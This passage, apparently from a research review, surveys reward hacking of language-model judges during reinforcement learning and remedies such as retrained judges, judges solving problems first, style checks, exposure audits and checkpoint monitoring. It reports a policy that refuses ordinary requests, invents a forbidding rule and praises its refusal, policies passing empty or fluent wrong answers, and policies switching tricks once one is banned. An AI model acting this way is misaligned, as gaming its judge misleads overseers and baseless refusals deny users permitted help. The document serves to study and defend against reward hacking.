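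Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a favorable assessment of its refusal. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons in a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Its strategy thus deceived two much stronger models, neither of which had graded the policy during training.

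Agreement with the gold judge did not predict how training would turn out. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 0.88 on agreement and a smaller reasoning judge scored 0.86, yet training with them had very different results. Detailed grading criteria raised the first judge's agreement to 0.90, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented exploitation. A refusal would presumably fail against a factual reference answer, so this exploit is less of a threat when the judge has one. More generally, a high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that a policy has improved.

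Stronger judges help in some settings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with lists of grading criteria, and checked the judges against a panel of reference models. The panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria newly credited by the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, in medicine and 19–28% in science, and these shares did not grow during training.

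### Changing the judge

Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge of Su and colleagues to reject empty answers. They cut 20,000 model responses down to their first sentences, labeled these "incorrect" and added them to the judge's 160,000 training examples. The new judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, compared with 1.1% and 11.5% before. Its agreement with people barely changed, with a kappa of 0.90 instead of 0.91. This is an easy and worthwhile measure against known tricks, but it probably wouldn't help against fluent mistakes.

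Having the judge reason and taking a majority vote of five is less dependable. It lowered the average acceptance of empty responses from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 88% to 0% on GSM8K, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended questions. Factual answers often make no sense without the question, so this remedy suits them poorly.

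When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which gives its verdict without reasoning, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. Lyu and colleagues also saw no exploitation of a smaller xVerify model. A judge that doesn't reason offers fewer openings to empty answers, but that isn't enough to protect it, since policies easily fooled Wang's judges, which also answered in one word. Training on comparing answers with references probably protected xVerify.

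A panel of judges did little to filter out fluent mistakes. Zhou had models from three families regrade the trained model's answers, and counted an answer as correct only if all three accepted it. In the most favorable of three runs, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of them.

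Having the judge answer the question first worked much better. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the program accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

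The method depends on the judge's ability to answer the question itself. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. On programming tasks, a weaker judge did slightly worse when it committed to its own solution first. On factual questions, a judge that can't answer correctly would reject correct answers, and Yue and Vance showed how such rejections can train a policy to refuse a whole category of questions.

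### Rules against particular tricks

A rule can reject suspicious answers regardless of the judge's verdict. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code-like text, which led the judge to accept wrong results. The paper reports that adding a general check of the output's style prevented further reward hacking.

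Narrow rules are easier to evade. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one kind of empty answer banned. In the two runs where they banned the kind that the policy had exploited first, the policy moved to another kind, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Requiring every response to contain a recognizable final answer would probably be harder to evade than a list of banned phrases, although it wouldn't stop fluent but wrong answers.

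### Checks before and during training

An exposure audit takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy and tested each judge on 471 problems with every known trick. For three judges not used to develop the method, a cut-off taken from the earlier runs correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. The audit can't detect unknown tricks. It also predicts only the first trick the policy exploits, and in several runs another trick later replaced it.

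Researchers therefore also need to check the policy's current answers while training continues. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 new answers at every checkpoint, which revealed the collapse. GPT-4o had agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.93), and it can easily reject gibberish. Another language model is a weaker check for fluent mistakes. In Zhou's study, judges from other companies accepted more and more of them, so people or an answer key are safer for catching these.

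Grading against an answer key still needs some human supervision. Wang read 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the grading program had marked wrong against the key. Of these, 17 were right, and the program had picked up the wrong number from the text.

Detecting a severe failure takes far fewer labels than detecting a small problem. By the end of Zhou's training, at least 78% of the accepted answers were wrong, so a person who read ten of them would almost certainly have noticed.

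Repeated checks can also show when to stop training. In the medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, an independent test. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving.
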